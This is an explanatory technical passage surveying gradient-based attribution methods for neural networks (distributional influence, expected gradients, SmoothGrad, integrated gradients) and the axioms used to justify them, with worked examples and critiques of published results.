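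This comparison is fairer because both rankings apply to the same units, and it is good evidence that a unit can be very active without mattering much to the class. The improvement over the original network is harder to interpret. Leino and colleagues tried many combinations of unit counts and kept those with the best recall, while the original network had no such tuning. Removing units also weakens the competing classes, which makes a prediction of "chainsaw" more likely. A faithful account of the original network should reproduce its failures, including the 86% of chainsaws it missed, so an expert that finds most of them describes the network less accurately even though it classifies better. The experts that matched the original's recall with 1% of the units are more relevant to faithfulness, although equal recall doesn't guarantee that they recognised the same photographs.

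### Influence and attribution on the same units

Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, came closer to a fair comparison. Two of them had helped introduce IG, and they extended it to hidden units with a score they call conductance. For unit j, it amounts to

∫₀¹ ∂f/∂zⱼ × zⱼ′(α) dα

where zⱼ′(α) is the rate at which the unit's activation changes along the path from baseline to input. Conductances over a layer add up to f(x) − f(x′), so the score is an attribution. Leaving out zⱼ′(α) gives the influence of the unit, averaged along the same path.

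One experiment switched off filters (groups of units that share weights) one at a time and measured the correlation between their scores and the resulting drops in output. It used 100 photographs for an image network and 100 texts for a network that detects whether a review is positive.

| Score | Correlation, image network | Correlation, review network |
|---|---|---|
| Influence along the path | 0.49 | −0.43 |
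| Conductance | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Gradient × activation | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Activation | 0.07 | 0.19 |

In the image network, switching off the ten filters with the highest influence scores changed only 5 of 100 predictions, while switching off ten or fewer filters chosen by conductance was enough to change 97. Dhamdhere and colleagues discount the high correlations for gradient × activation because that score calculates something close to the effect of removing one filter at a time.

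They explain the negative correlation with a small example. Suppose a hidden unit computes z = −x and the output is z. Moving x from 0 to 1 lowers the output by 1, but the unit's influence is +1, which they consider the wrong sign. The sign is correct for an influence, since raising z by 1 would raise the output by 1. The output fell because z fell. Leino and colleagues make a similar reply, and see no reason why influences should add up to a difference in output.

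Switching off a unit replaces its activation with zero, so the effect depends on the activation as well as the slope. Influence leaves out the activation, which makes it a poor guide to the effect of removing a unit. But Leino and colleagues also tested influence by removing units, so they can't dismiss this result as irrelevant. In their VGG16 layer the activations are never negative, so they can't reverse the sign of the effect, but a unit with a steep slope and a tiny activation can still rank too high.

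None of this tests averaging over data, because the influence scores came from paths for individual inputs. Another experiment by Dhamdhere and colleagues comes closer. They combined each filter's scores over about 30 training photographs per class, kept the highest-scoring filters and trained a simple classifier on them to tell five classes apart. Across four such sets of classes, accuracy with 20 filters was 72.5% when the filters were chosen by influence, 87.8% when chosen by conductance, which is an attribution, and 60.5% when chosen by activation. Influence also beat activation on VGG16.

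### Later uses

*Feature-Wise Bias Amplification* (2018), from the group that introduced distributional influence, uses it to repair classifiers that predict one class more often than it occurs in the data. It traces part of this bias to training, which can give too much weight to many weakly informative features. The remedy, which resembles the class experts, keeps the features with the most positive and most negative influence and removes the rest. It chooses how many of each to keep by minimising the bias without reducing accuracy on the training data. On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, this cut the bias from 7.7% to 0.2% and raised accuracy from 79.6% to 79.9%. For a classifier that tells birds from frogs, the bias fell from 1.8% to 0.4% and accuracy rose from 93% to 94%.

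These useful results don't depend on the averaging. The slice came just before the last layer, and the rest of the network was linear. A linear function has the same gradient everywhere, so each feature's influence was its weight, whatever the distribution of interest.

*Influence Paths for Characterizing Subject-Verb Number Agreement in LSTM Language Models* (Lu, Mardziel et al., 2020) traces influence along routes through a language model. *Influence Patterns for Explaining Information Flow in BERT* (Lu, Wang et al., 2020) does so by averaging gradients along a straight line from a baseline to each sentence.

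The group's software, TruLens, has also moved towards explaining single inputs. *Exploring Conceptual Soundness with TruLens* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2022) presents it as a way to check whether a model uses features that suit its task. Users can choose the slice, the quantity of interest and the distribution of interest. But for one method in TruLens' *Attribution Methods*, the default distribution is a single point, so the user gets an attribution for one input and no average over data. The software also multiplies the gradient by the activation for this method unless the user turns this off.

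## What do expected gradients and SmoothGrad average?

Expected gradients (EG) also use a whole dataset, but they explain a single prediction. The data only supply the baselines. Erion and colleagues, who proposed the method in 2019 and published the journal version in 2021, compute integrated gradients from many baselines x′ to the same input x and average the results:

EGᵢ(x) = E[ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) ]

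E stands for the average over baselines x′ from the data and over values of α spread evenly between 0 and 1. Averaging over α replaces the integral in IG.

A doctor who hasn't seen a patient's blood sugar result considers the range of values that patients have, rather than assuming it is 0. Expected gradients treats a missing input the same way.

By completeness, the EG scores add up to f(x) minus the average output over the baselines, so they explain why this prediction differs from the average. In the running example, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), with baselines uniform on 0 to 2, the average output is 0.75. At x = 2 the output is 1, so EG is 0.25.

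Averaging the baselines first and running IG once would give a different result here. The average baseline is 1, where the output is already 1, so IG would give 0. In a linear model the two calculations agree, and each input's score is its slope times the difference between its value and its average. An input with an average value then gets a score of zero, so EG only partly fixes IG's problem of giving zero to inputs that match their baseline.

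### EG is not the average gradient

The average gradient over the same data is 0.5. It depends only on the model and the data, while EG also depends on the input. EG is −0.75 at x = 0, −0.25 at x = 0.5 and 0.25 from x = 1 onwards. The negative scores mean that a low x leaves the output below average, not that raising x lowers the output, which never happens with this function.

Another difference is that the average gradient takes gradients at real examples, while EG takes them at points on the lines between pairs of examples. For photographs, these points look like double exposures.

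If the explained inputs and the baselines come from the same distribution, the average of the EG scores over the dataset is exactly zero for every feature, so it can't describe the whole model.

To see why, swap the input and the baseline. The line between them consists of the same points, so the average slope along it stays the same, but the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ changes sign. Therefore

IGᵢ(x, x′) = −IGᵢ(x′, x)

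Averaging EG over the data means averaging IG over all pairs of examples. Each pair occurs in both orders with equal weight, and a feature's two scores cancel, so each feature's average is zero. Completeness alone would only show that these averages add up to zero across features.

A global ranking therefore has to discard the signs. Erion and colleagues define a feature's global importance as its average absolute score over the dataset, which is about 0.28 for the example function.

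This ranking can still differ from a ranking by average gradient, because the absolute EG scores also reflect how much each input varies in the data. In the investor's model, C = 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂, suppose that across many investors the first investment is on average $50,000 away from its mean, and the second $1,000. The average absolute scores are then $52,500 and $10,000, so the first investment ranks higher, whereas the average gradients of 1.05 and 10 would rank the second higher.

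Signed averages become useful when the inputs and the baselines come from different groups. If the inputs are uniform on 1 to 2 and the baselines on 0 to 1, the average EG score is 0.5, the gap between the groups' average outputs. With several features, each feature's average score would be its share of the gap, such as the gap in predicted risk between patients at two hospitals.

### Computing EG by sampling

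Since EG averages over both baselines and positions on the line, one can sample both at once:

1. Draw a baseline x′ from the training data and a number α between 0 and 1.
2. Compute the gradient at x′ + α(x − x′) and multiply each slope by xᵢ − x′ᵢ.
3. Repeat, and average the results.

Single draws are very noisy. In the running example with x = 2, a baseline of 0.4 and an α of 0.25 give the point 0.8, where the slope is 1, so the result is 1.6. With the same baseline and an α of 0.5, the point is 1.2, where the slope is 0, so the result is 0. The standard deviation of a single draw is about 0.6, more than twice the correct score of 0.25. The standard error is 0.06 with 100 draws and just under 0.03 with 500. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* reports that EG converges more slowly than IG with the same number of samples.

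### One draw per training step

Erion and colleagues designed EG mainly for training. They add a penalty on the model's attributions to the usual training loss, which lets them specify how a model should use its inputs. For photographs, they penalise differences between the scores of neighbouring pixels, and for genes, differences between the global importance of related genes. In a model of patient survival, the penalty favours concentrating most of the importance in a few features.

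Using IG for this would take 20 to 300 extra gradient calls per example at every step. With EG, Erion and colleagues found that a single draw per example was enough. Training takes many small steps, so the errors of individual draws largely average out, much as the errors from estimating the loss on small batches do. Over one pass through the data, every training example also serves as a baseline. Shifting the batch by one place gives each example its neighbour as a baseline, so the computer doesn't have to read extra data.

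The averaging isn't exact, because these penalties aren't linear. If two draws for a pixel give 1 and −1, their average is 0, but the average of their absolute values is 1. A penalty computed from single draws therefore also penalizes scores that vary between baselines. This may be harmless in training, but one draw is far too few for explaining a prediction. Erion and colleagues used 100 draws for their published maps.

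Penalising EG worked better than penalising the plain gradient. In one experiment, a model predicted how leukaemia patients' cells would respond to drugs, using a network of known gene interactions to decide which genes were related. The EG penalty improved the predictions significantly, but the same penalty on gradients didn't. A randomly rewired gene network didn't help either, which is good evidence that the biological information caused the improvement. Saturation is one likely reason the gradient penalty failed. At x = 2 the running function has a slope of zero, so a penalty on the slope there would change nothing, even though the output depends on x.

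On CIFAR-10, the smoothness penalty more than doubled accuracy on very noisy test images but reduced accuracy on clean images from 93% to 85%. A weaker penalty, which kept accuracy within one percentage point, made the model modestly more robust. The maps are smoother because training with the penalty changed the model, not because the explanation method improved.

### SmoothGrad

SmoothGrad needs neither a dataset nor a baseline. It adds random noise ε to the input many times and averages the gradients:

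SmoothGradᵢ(x) = E[ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x + ε) ]

The noise is usually Gaussian, with mean zero and the same standard deviation σ for every input. Like the saliency map, SmoothGrad is an influence, but it describes a small region rather than a single point. This can help because a network's slopes may fluctuate sharply over tiny distances.

For the running function at x = 2 with σ = 1, a noisy copy falls below 1, where the slope is 1, with probability about 0.16, so SmoothGrad is about 0.16. With σ = 0.5 it is 0.02, and with σ = 2 it is 0.31. The noise level determines how widely SmoothGrad samples gradients around x, so choosing it helps define what SmoothGrad measures, as choosing the baseline does for IG.

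The methods now give five different numbers for the same function at the same input:

| Method | Score at x = 2 | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | 0 | Slope at the input |
| SmoothGrad, σ = 1 | 0.16 | Average slope near the input |
| Distributional influence, data uniform on 0 to 2 | 0.5 | Average slope over the data |
| IG, baseline 0 | 1 | Rise in output from the baseline |
| EG, baselines uniform on 0 to 2 | 0.25 | Output above the data's average |

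*Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks* (Zhou, Ma and colleagues, 2024) explains why adding noise to the input removes noise from the map. Averaging the model's output over noisy copies of each input x defines a smoothed model. The gradient of this smoothed model equals the original model's average gradient over the noisy copies, so SmoothGrad estimates it with no error except sampling error. Drawing more copies reduces that error, but only reducing the noise level σ brings the result closer to the raw gradient.

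The Gaussian is one of many ways to weight the neighbourhood, and Zhou and colleagues construct four others. Their argument also shows that a SmoothGrad map describes the smoothed model, so it describes the original well only if the two behave similarly. At x = 2, for example, the smoothed version of the running function outputs about 0.92 and is still rising, while the original outputs 1 and is flat.

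### SmoothGrad as a local linear fit

LIME, which doesn't use gradients, changes an input at random, records the model's outputs and fits a simple model to them. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues, 2021) proves that a version of LIME gives the same answer as SmoothGrad on average. This version draws samples from a Gaussian centred on the input and fits an ordinary least-squares linear model, without weighting the samples or penalising complexity. The proof applies Stein's identity to that Gaussian.

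SmoothGrad needs fewer samples than the linear fit, though. The number of samples in its guarantee grows with the logarithm of the number of inputs, while the number for the linear fit grows slightly faster than the number of inputs itself. In experiments, both methods needed far fewer samples than their guarantees require, and SmoothGrad converged faster. This makes sense because one gradient contains a slope for every input, while one query returns a single number.

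Agarwal and colleagues state the theorem for any function, but Stein's identity doesn't hold for functions with jumps. For example, a function that jumps from 0 to 1 at x = 1 has zero slope everywhere else, so SmoothGrad gives 0, but a line fitted around x = 2 with σ = 1 has a slope of 0.24. Decision trees are also flat between jumps, so the linear fit is much more informative for them.

They also proved that SmoothGrad is stable. If G is the largest size of the gradient, the explanation changes by at most G/(2σ) for each unit of distance that the input moves. For the running function with σ = 1, the limit is 0.5. Moving from x = 2 to x = 1 changes SmoothGrad by 0.34, from 0.16 to 0.5. The saliency map has no such limit, because even a tiny move across the corner can change its score from 0 to 1. Stability is useful when two nearly identical patients should get similar explanations, but it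 doesn't establish faithfulness, since a method that returned the same map for every input would also be perfectly stable.

### EG with Gaussian baselines, and GradientSHAP

*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* points out a resemblance between SmoothGrad and EG. If the baselines are noisy copies of the input, so that x′ = x + ε, then x − x′ = −ε and EG becomes

EGᵢ(x) = E[ −εᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ (x + (1 − α)ε) ]

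(The article omits the minus sign from this formula.) Both methods average gradients at noisy copies of the input. SmoothGrad uses the full noise ε each time, while EG uses a random fraction of it.

In a linear model, the slopes are constant and the noise averages to zero, so the factor −εᵢ makes every score from this version of EG zero, while SmoothGrad returns the correct slopes. By completeness, the EG scores add up to the difference between f(x) and the average output over the noisy copies, which depends on how the function curves around x. For the running function at x = 2 with σ = 1, the difference is 0.08, because some noisy copies fall in the stretch where the output is lower.

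GradientSHAP is a common name for EG in software. Some implementations also add Gaussian noise to the input before drawing the line to each baseline, which combines EG with the idea behind SmoothGrad. The name refers to SHAP, a family of methods based on Shapley values. GradientSHAP approximates these values under assumptions such as independent features and a model that is close to linear between baseline and input. When the assumptions don't hold, the approximation can be poor. In the earlier shoe example, integrating along the straight line assigned all the credit to the left shoe, while the Shapley value divided it equally.

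### Which baselines should count?

EG requires choosing a distribution of baselines instead of a single baseline, and *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* asks whether this only postpones the problem. The usual choice is the whole training set, which is easy to justify if the goal is to explain why a prediction differs from the average. However, the training set can contain baselines that few people would consider neutral.

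In *A Canonical Background Distribution for Shapley Attribution*, Hentschel (2026) argues that the question should determine the reference data, which people too often choose for convenience. To explain why a model produced a particular output instead of its unconditional prediction, he favours observed examples localised around a neutral prediction. His argument is about Shapley values, but EG also requires a choice of reference data.

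The choice of baselines can change each input's score even when the total stays the same. Suppose a model adds two inputs, and the data are (0, 0), (1, 1) and (4, 0), with outputs of 0, 2 and 4. The average output is 2. For the input (3, 3), EG over all three examples gives 1.33 to the first input and 2.67 to the second. Only (1, 1) has an output equal to the average, and using it as the sole baseline gives 2 to each input. Both sets of scores add up to 4.

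Hentschel's proposal seems well suited to asking why a prediction differs from the average, since none of its baselines has an extreme prediction. But a confident classifier may give almost every example a probability near 0 or 1. If its average prediction is 0.5, very few real examples will have a neutral prediction.

*Weighted Average Gradients for Feature Attribution* (Tran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) keeps a mixed set of baselines but gives some more weight. The method computes an IG map for each baseline and counts how many of the map's highest-scoring pixels it must remove to halve the model's output. Each baseline's weight is inversely proportional to that count. If one map requires removing 1,000 pixels and another 4,000, the first baseline gets four times the weight of the second.

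Tran and colleagues compared this weighted method with EG on six image classifiers, using five to ten baselines per photograph. One test removed pixels in order of their scores and measured the confidence that remained. The weighted method lowered this measure by 24% to 35%, but this is weak evidence of greater faithfulness because the weights come from a removal test. The other test measured how well the highest-scoring pixels overlapped with the labelled object, and overlap rose by 10% to 17% on five of the networks. On VGG19, they state a gain of 15%, but the means they print, 0.427 and 0.457, imply 7%. The overlap test depends less on the weights, but it only measures location.

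They also argue that weighting makes the scores more stable, by analogy with a statistical theorem about combining noisy measurements. That theorem applies when all the measurements estimate the same quantity. IG scores from different baselines don't, because each baseline compares the input with a different reference point. Since the weights depend on the input, two photographs may also have different reference populations, which makes their scores harder to compare.

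Another option is to specify a neutral output and use the model to find the baseline. *FRInGe* (Martino and Tschiatschek, 2026) defines "no information" as a prediction that gives every class the same probability, which is 0.1% each for a classifier with 1,000 classes. The method changes the photograph in small steps so that the model's prediction moves towards this uniform one along a shortest path between probability distributions. It then adds up the gradients along the resulting sequence of images, and doesn't need to average over baselines.

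Martino and Tschiatschek tested FRInGe on six ImageNet classifiers against ten other methods, including EG. Its clearest success was on a test of whether the model's confidence rises in proportion to the scores of the pixels added to an image, where it had the best average on five of the six networks. On Inception-v3, it scored 0.761, compared with 0.673 for IG. But in the corresponding removal test on the same network, where lower is better, SmoothGrad scored 0.373 and FRInGe 0.444. A method that gradually blurs the image did best on the tests that consider only the order of the pixels. Martino and Tschiatschek suggest that it may have benefited because those tests also used blurring.

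FRInGe doesn't remove all the choices. Its steps may stop before the prediction is uniform, and the scores then measure contributions to the difference from the last image reached. The route also depends on terms that keep the changes smooth, and the scores were worse without them. The baseline therefore depends partly on an assumption about images, not only on the model.

### Averages over a neighbourhood

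In *Local Path Integration for Attribution*, Yang, Akhtar and colleagues do the opposite of Hentschel and choose baselines whose outputs resemble the input's. They group a classifier's training images into clusters with similar outputs. For a new image, they take representative baselines from its cluster and average the IG scores, as EG does. They argue that EG with baselines from the whole dataset often gives too much importance to the background.

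Yang and colleagues argue against distant baselines using a function with two regions. When both inputs are at most 1, the output is x₁ + 3x₂. When both are above 1, it is 3x₁ + x₂. With a baseline of (0, 0), IG gives scores of 2.5 and 3.5 at (1.5, 1.5), and 10 and 6 at (4, 4). They consider this misleading because the first input counts three times as much as the second at both points. A baseline in the same region would give scores in a ratio of 3 to 1.

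But the original scores are correct as attributions. Most of the path from (0, 0) to (1.5, 1.5) lies in the region where the second input has the steeper slope, so the second input accounts for more of the rise. The objection is about influence at the input. Nearby baselines bring the attribution closer to that influence, but they also bring back saturation. In the running example, all inputs from 1 to 2 have the same output, so they would fall into the same cluster. With baselines from this cluster, x = 2 gets a score of 0. More generally, baselines with outputs similar to the input's leave only a small difference to explain.

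Yang and colleagues expect a large sample from the neighbourhood to vary enough to avoid this problem, and they report that their method outperformed earlier path methods on two ImageNet classifiers. Their expectation may well hold for photographs, where images with similar outputs can have very different pixels, but it fails for the running function, so it can't hold in general.

*Visualizing and Generalizing Integrated Attributions* (Payne, Patrick and Fernandez) proposes averaging the gradient over any set of inputs, with any weights. For input features, this is the same formula as distributional influence. The paper presents EG and IG as special cases, but this isn't strictly true, because the formula leaves out their factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ.

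For the running function at x = 2, the unweighted average slope along all of EG's lines is about 0.15, and the average distance from the baselines is 1. Their product is about 0.15, but EG is 0.25 because it gives longer lines more weight, and lines from low baselines are longer and steeper on average.

The proposal is still useful for choosing the scale of an explanation. One version averages the gradient over a ball around the input, and the user sets the radius. For the running function at x = 2, the average is 0 for a radius of 1 or less and 0.17 for a radius of 1.5. SmoothGrad is similar, but it averages over a Gaussian around the input instead of a ball.

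For their ImageNet maps, Payne and colleagues drew lines from the input towards 100 reference images and took five random points on each line within the ball. These points are as likely to be near the centre of the ball as near its edge. Points sampled uniformly from the ball would almost all be near the edge, because almost all the volume of a high-dimensional ball lies there. The maps therefore estimate a different average from the one in the paper's formula.

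On CIFAR-10, Payne and colleagues measured the correlation between the scores of removed pixels and the resulting change in output. It was 0.048 for IG and about 0.02 for their local average. The missing factor may explain part of this gap, since the test compares scores with changes in output, and an average slope doesn't have the units of an output. Slight changes to the image also altered the local average's scores much more than IG's. Some of that instability probably comes from sampling only 100 random points per image.

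## Which axioms lead to each method, and can they hold together?

The running function has five different scores at x = 2, and each is correct for what its method measures. To justify choosing one method, researchers list axioms, which are properties a score should have, and try to prove that only one method satisfies them all. Sundararajan and colleagues took this approach to integrated gradients (IG) because they could think of no experiment that would distinguish a bad explanation from a strange model or from side effects of altering the data. But a uniqueness proof is only as persuasive as its axioms. Sarpong and Commey argue that asking which of two explanations is correct usually amounts to asking which axioms one prefers.

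### Three axioms for the average gradient

Leino and colleagues derive distributional influence from three axioms about the score of input i, for a quantity of interest f and a distribution of interest P:

- Linear agreement: if f is a weighted sum of its inputs, each input's score is its weight.
- Distributional marginality: if two functions have the same slope for input i throughout the data (strictly, with probability 1 under P), input i gets the same score for both.
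- Distribution linearity: if P is a mixture of other distributions, the score under P is the same mixture of the scores under those distributions.

The proof starts with a distribution that puts all its weight on one point, a. Let s be the slope of f for input i at a, and compare f with the linear function s·xᵢ. By linear agreement, this function has a score of s. Both functions have the same slope at a, and no other point has any weight, so by distributional marginality f also has a score of s. The score for a point mass must therefore be the gradient at that point.

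Any other distribution is a mixture of point masses, in which the point a has weight P(a). By distribution linearity, the score is the same mixture of the gradients:

χᵢ(f, P) = ∫ ∂f/∂xᵢ (a) × P(a) da

For the running function, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), suppose half the data are at 0.5 and half at 1.5. At 0.5 the function has the same slope as x, so the score there is 1. At 1.5 it has the same slope as a constant, so the score there is 0. The score for the mixture is the average of the two, 0.5.

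Dropping any one of the three axioms allows other methods. The median slope violates only distribution linearity. The average squared slope violates only linear agreement, since a weight of 3 would get a score of 9. Averaging SmoothGrad over the data violates only distributional marginality, because the noisy copies can fall outside the data. Distribution linearity is probably the easiest of the three to reject, because someone who wants a typical slope could reasonably prefer the median, which a few extreme slopes hardly affect.

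Distributional marginality adapts a principle from cooperative game theory that applies only when two functions' slopes match at every possible input. Distributional marginality also covers functions whose slopes match only on the data, so it is stronger than the original principle, although Leino and colleagues call it weaker.

### Axioms for hidden units

Two more axioms extend the measure to units inside a network. Slice invariance requires a unit's score to stay the same wherever one cuts the network, as long as the unit computes the same activation and the output depends on it in the same way.

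The other axiom, preprocessing, links hidden units to inputs. Suppose one model takes a patient's weight, height and body mass index as inputs. Another takes only weight and height, computes the index in a hidden unit and then does the same calculation as the first model. The axiom requires the index to have the same influence in both models.

To score a unit, Leino and colleagues rewrite the network so that it passes the original inputs through unchanged alongside the unit's activation. The slice invariance axiom keeps the unit's score the same after this change, and the preprocessing axiom lets them treat the activation as an extra input. By the earlier theorem, the unit's score is then the average slope of the network's output with respect to that activation.

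They state that only their formula satisfies these two axioms. But the axioms only require the scores of units to match those of inputs, so a method that doubled every influence, for inputs and units alike, would also satisfy both. The second theorem therefore relies on the first, which has already fixed the measure for inputs.

### The axioms for integrated gradients

The axioms for IG concern a single input x and its baseline x′. The first six in this table come from Sundararajan and colleagues, and affine scale invariance comes from economics research on cost sharing.

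| Axiom | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Sensitivity | If x and x′ differ in one feature and have different outputs, that feature gets a nonzero score |
| Implementation invariance | Networks that compute the same function get the same scores |
| Linearity | The scores for a·f + b·g are a times the scores for f plus b times the scores for g |
| Dummy | An input that the function ignores gets a score of zero |
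| Completeness | The scores add up to f(x) − f(x′) |
| Symmetry | If swapping two inputs never changes the output, and they have equal values in x and equal values in x′, they get equal scores |
| Affine scale invariance | Changing an input's scale or zero point, consistently in x, x′ and the model, leaves the scores unchanged |

Linearity here is about combining models, so it differs from both linear agreement and distribution linearity.

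The plain gradient fails sensitivity because of saturation, as it does for the running function at x = 2. Sundararajan and colleagues also reject DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, two methods that pass scores backwards through the network. Both replace slopes with ratios of finite differences. These ratios don't follow the chain rule in general, so two networks that compute the same function can get different scores.

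Sundararajan and colleagues treat sensitivity as a consequence of completeness. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method and Extensions to Internal Neuron Attributions*, point out that this implication needs a further condition. A complete method could give all the credit to a feature that didn't change. IG can't do this, because its factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero for such a feature.

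The original paper also assumed too little to guarantee completeness, requiring only a continuous function with a gradient almost everywhere. *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients* (Lerma and Lucas, 2021) gives the counterexample of Cantor's staircase, which climbs continuously from 0 to 1 although its slope is zero almost everywhere. IG would give it a score of 0, but completeness requires 1. The paper proves completeness for functions with bounded steepness, provided that the gradient exists at almost every point of the path. Common networks meet the steepness condition, but a path can still run along a crease, where the gradient doesn't exist, as in the earlier example of max(x₁, x₂).

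Researchers still check new methods against this list of axioms. Michiels and colleagues do so for their causal version of IG, which fails the dummy axiom because it can assign credit to a gene that the model does not use.

### From cost sharing to path methods

Economists faced a similar problem when dividing the cost of a shared project among people who demand different amounts of it. IG uses the same formula as their Aumann–Shapley method. *Paths and consistency in additive cost sharing* (Friedman, 2004) proved that additive cost-sharing methods are sums of path methods. An earlier working paper by Friedman describes additive methods that satisfy the dummy axiom as weighted averages of possibly infinitely many path methods.

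Sundararajan and colleagues used this theorem to claim that only path methods satisfy implementation invariance, dummy, linearity and completeness. But Friedman's theorem assumes that costs never fall when demand rises and that nobody pays a negative share, whereas a network's output can fall as an input rises, and attributions can be negative. Lundstrom and colleagues show that, without these assumptions, the claim is false if the paths must be monotone, meaning that no input reverses direction.

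A path that overshoots shows what can happen. Take f = x₁x₂, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 1):

| Step | Change in output | Input that gets the credit |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ rises from 0 to 2 | 0 | x₁ |
| x₂ rises from 0 to 1 | 2 | x₂ |
| x₁ falls back from 2 to 1 | −1 | x₁ |

The scores are −1 and 2, which add up to the correct total of 1. This method satisfies all four axioms, but it gives x₁ a negative score, which no average of monotone paths could do here because raising x₁ never lowers the output.

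Lundstrom and colleagues exclude such methods with another axiom, non-decreasing positivity, which says that no score may be negative if moving inputs from their baseline values towards their actual values never lowers the output. Only averages of monotone path methods satisfy this axiom together with completeness, linearity and dummy. They prove this for functions with continuous gradients and extend it to ReLU networks, as long as almost all the paths do not run along creases. They leave open whether every method that satisfies the other three axioms is an average of path methods of some kind.

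The Shapley value, which averages over all the orders in which inputs could change, also satisfies the repaired theorem's axioms, so the theorem still doesn't single out IG.

### Singling out the straight line

Sundararajan and colleagues claimed that IG is the only single-path method that satisfies symmetry. For f = x₁x₂ and a path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the score of x₁ is the area under the path and the score of x₂ is the area above it. IG's straight path makes these areas equal, but a path that bends to one side doesn't.

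But symmetry applies only when the two inputs have equal values at both ends of the path. Lerma and Lucas construct a method that uses the straight line in those cases and a curve in others, so it satisfies symmetry without being IG. They admit the example is artificial and see no reason to use it instead of the straight line.

Adding affine scale invariance to symmetry singles out IG. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove that IG is the only monotone path method that satisfies both axioms. One can rescale the inputs so that every baseline value is 0 and every input value is 1. The inputs then have equal values at each end of the path, so symmetry forces them to change together along the diagonal. Undoing the rescaling turns the diagonal into the straight line from x′ to x.

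Their other characterizations don't assume a single path:

| Axioms | Functions covered |
|---|---|
| Linearity, completeness, affine scale invariance, non-decreasing positivity and proportionality | Smooth functions and ReLU networks |
| Linearity, completeness, dummy and symmetric monotonicity | Smooth functions; ReLU networks need a modified version or non-decreasing positivity |
| A rule for products of powers, and continuity under Taylor approximation | Smooth functions |

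Proportionality requires each input's score to be proportional to its value when the output depends only on the sum of the inputs and the baseline is zero. Suppose two people invest $1 million and $3 million in a project that makes a dollar of profit for each dollar invested beyond the first $3 million. Under IG, they get $250,000 and $750,000 of the $1 million profit. Under the Shapley value, they get $500,000 each, because neither investment would make a profit alone. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn concede that proportionality seems better suited to sharing costs than to explaining models.

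Symmetric monotonicity applies to each input's score divided by that input's difference from its baseline. If one input's slope is never greater than another's anywhere between the inputs' baseline and actual values, its score per unit of difference must not be greater either. The two inputs can belong to different models.

For a product of powers with a baseline of zero, IG divides the output in proportion to the exponents. With x₁²x₂, IG gives two-thirds of the output to x₁ and one-third to x₂, while the Shapley value gives half to each. A Taylor series expresses a smooth function as a sum of such products, so this rule extends to the whole function as long as the scores for better approximations get closer to the function's own scores.

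These results identify IG precisely, but the rule for products mostly restates what IG does, so it won't persuade someone who prefers the Shapley value's equal split. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn doubt that any one method is best, and suggest using IG where its more distinctive axioms suit the problem.

*Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) notes that weighting some points on the path more than others generally breaks the completeness axiom. For example, if each point α has weight 2α, the weights still average 1 over the path, but the score for the running function at x = 2 with a baseline of 0 falls from 1 to 0.5. This is because the function rises only in the half of the path with the lower weights.

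### Axioms for a distribution of baselines

Lundstrom and colleagues also adapt the axioms to expected gradients (EG). Implementation invariance, linearity, dummy and affine scale invariance carry over directly. The others need new versions:

| Axiom | Version for a distribution of baselines |
|---|---|
| Completeness | The scores add up to f(x) minus the average output over the baselines |
| Sensitivity | If the baselines differ from x only in one feature, and their average output differs from f(x), that feature gets a nonzero score |
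| Symmetry | Interchangeable inputs with equal values in x get equal scores if swapping them leaves the distribution of baselines unchanged |
| Non-decreasing positivity | If the output never falls on the way from any of the baselines to x, no score is negative |

EG satisfies all of these axioms, but the average of Shapley values over the same baselines does too, so the axioms don't uniquely determine EG.

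### Changes of coordinates, and other kinds of consistency

Affine scale invariance only covers rescaling each input separately. A stricter requirement also covers coordinates that mix the inputs, which is relevant to hidden layers because researchers often describe activations by directions that combine many units. Under this requirement, a method must follow the same path whichever coordinates describe it, and must give no credit to a coordinate that has the same value at both ends of the path. Among averages of monotone paths, only IG meets both conditions.

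Take a baseline of (0, 0), an input of (1, 1), and the coordinates u = (x₁ + x₂)/2 and v = (x₂ − x₁)/2. Between baseline and input, u rises from 0 to 1, while v is 0 at both ends. On the straight line v never moves, so it gets no credit for any function. Any other monotone route moves v away from 0 and back. For the function −u·v², the credit for v is then

∫ −2uv dv = ∫ v² du

The two sides are equal by integration by parts. The right side is positive for every route that leaves the straight line, because u rises whenever the point moves. Averaging over several routes therefore can't cancel the unwanted credit.

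Sarpong and Commey state SHAP's consistency axiom as a condition on two models. If a feature contributes at least as much in the first model as in the second, whichever other features are present, its score in the first must be at least as high.

IG breaks SHAP's consistency axiom. In the earlier shoe example, the model min(x₁, x₂) counts the pairs made from one left shoe and three right shoes, with a baseline of no shoes. The model x₁x₂/3 has the same output whenever each kind of shoe is either all present or all absent. The axiom therefore requires the right shoes to have the same score in both models, but IG gives them 0 for min(x₁, x₂) and 0.5 for x₁x₂/3. The models differ only at intermediate quantities, which lie on IG's path but aren't used to compute Shapley values.

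Consistency has yet another meaning in cost sharing, where it concerns how a rule for two people extends to larger groups. Friedman proves that the Aumann–Shapley method is the only consistent additive extension of its two-person version.

### A linear model that separates influence from attribution

Linear agreement and completeness can't both hold, even with only one input. Take f(x) = 2x, with an input of 3 and a baseline of 0. Linear agreement requires a score of 2, but completeness requires 6. They agree only in special cases, such as when the input is one unit above its baseline.

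*Feature Attribution from First Principles* (Taimeskhanov and Garreau, 2025) proves that completeness and dummy fix the scores of any function that depends on a single feature, even when the function has other inputs. That feature gets f(xⱼ) − f(x′ⱼ), and every other feature gets zero. Linearity then extends the result to every linear model, where each input's score must be its weight times its difference from the baseline.

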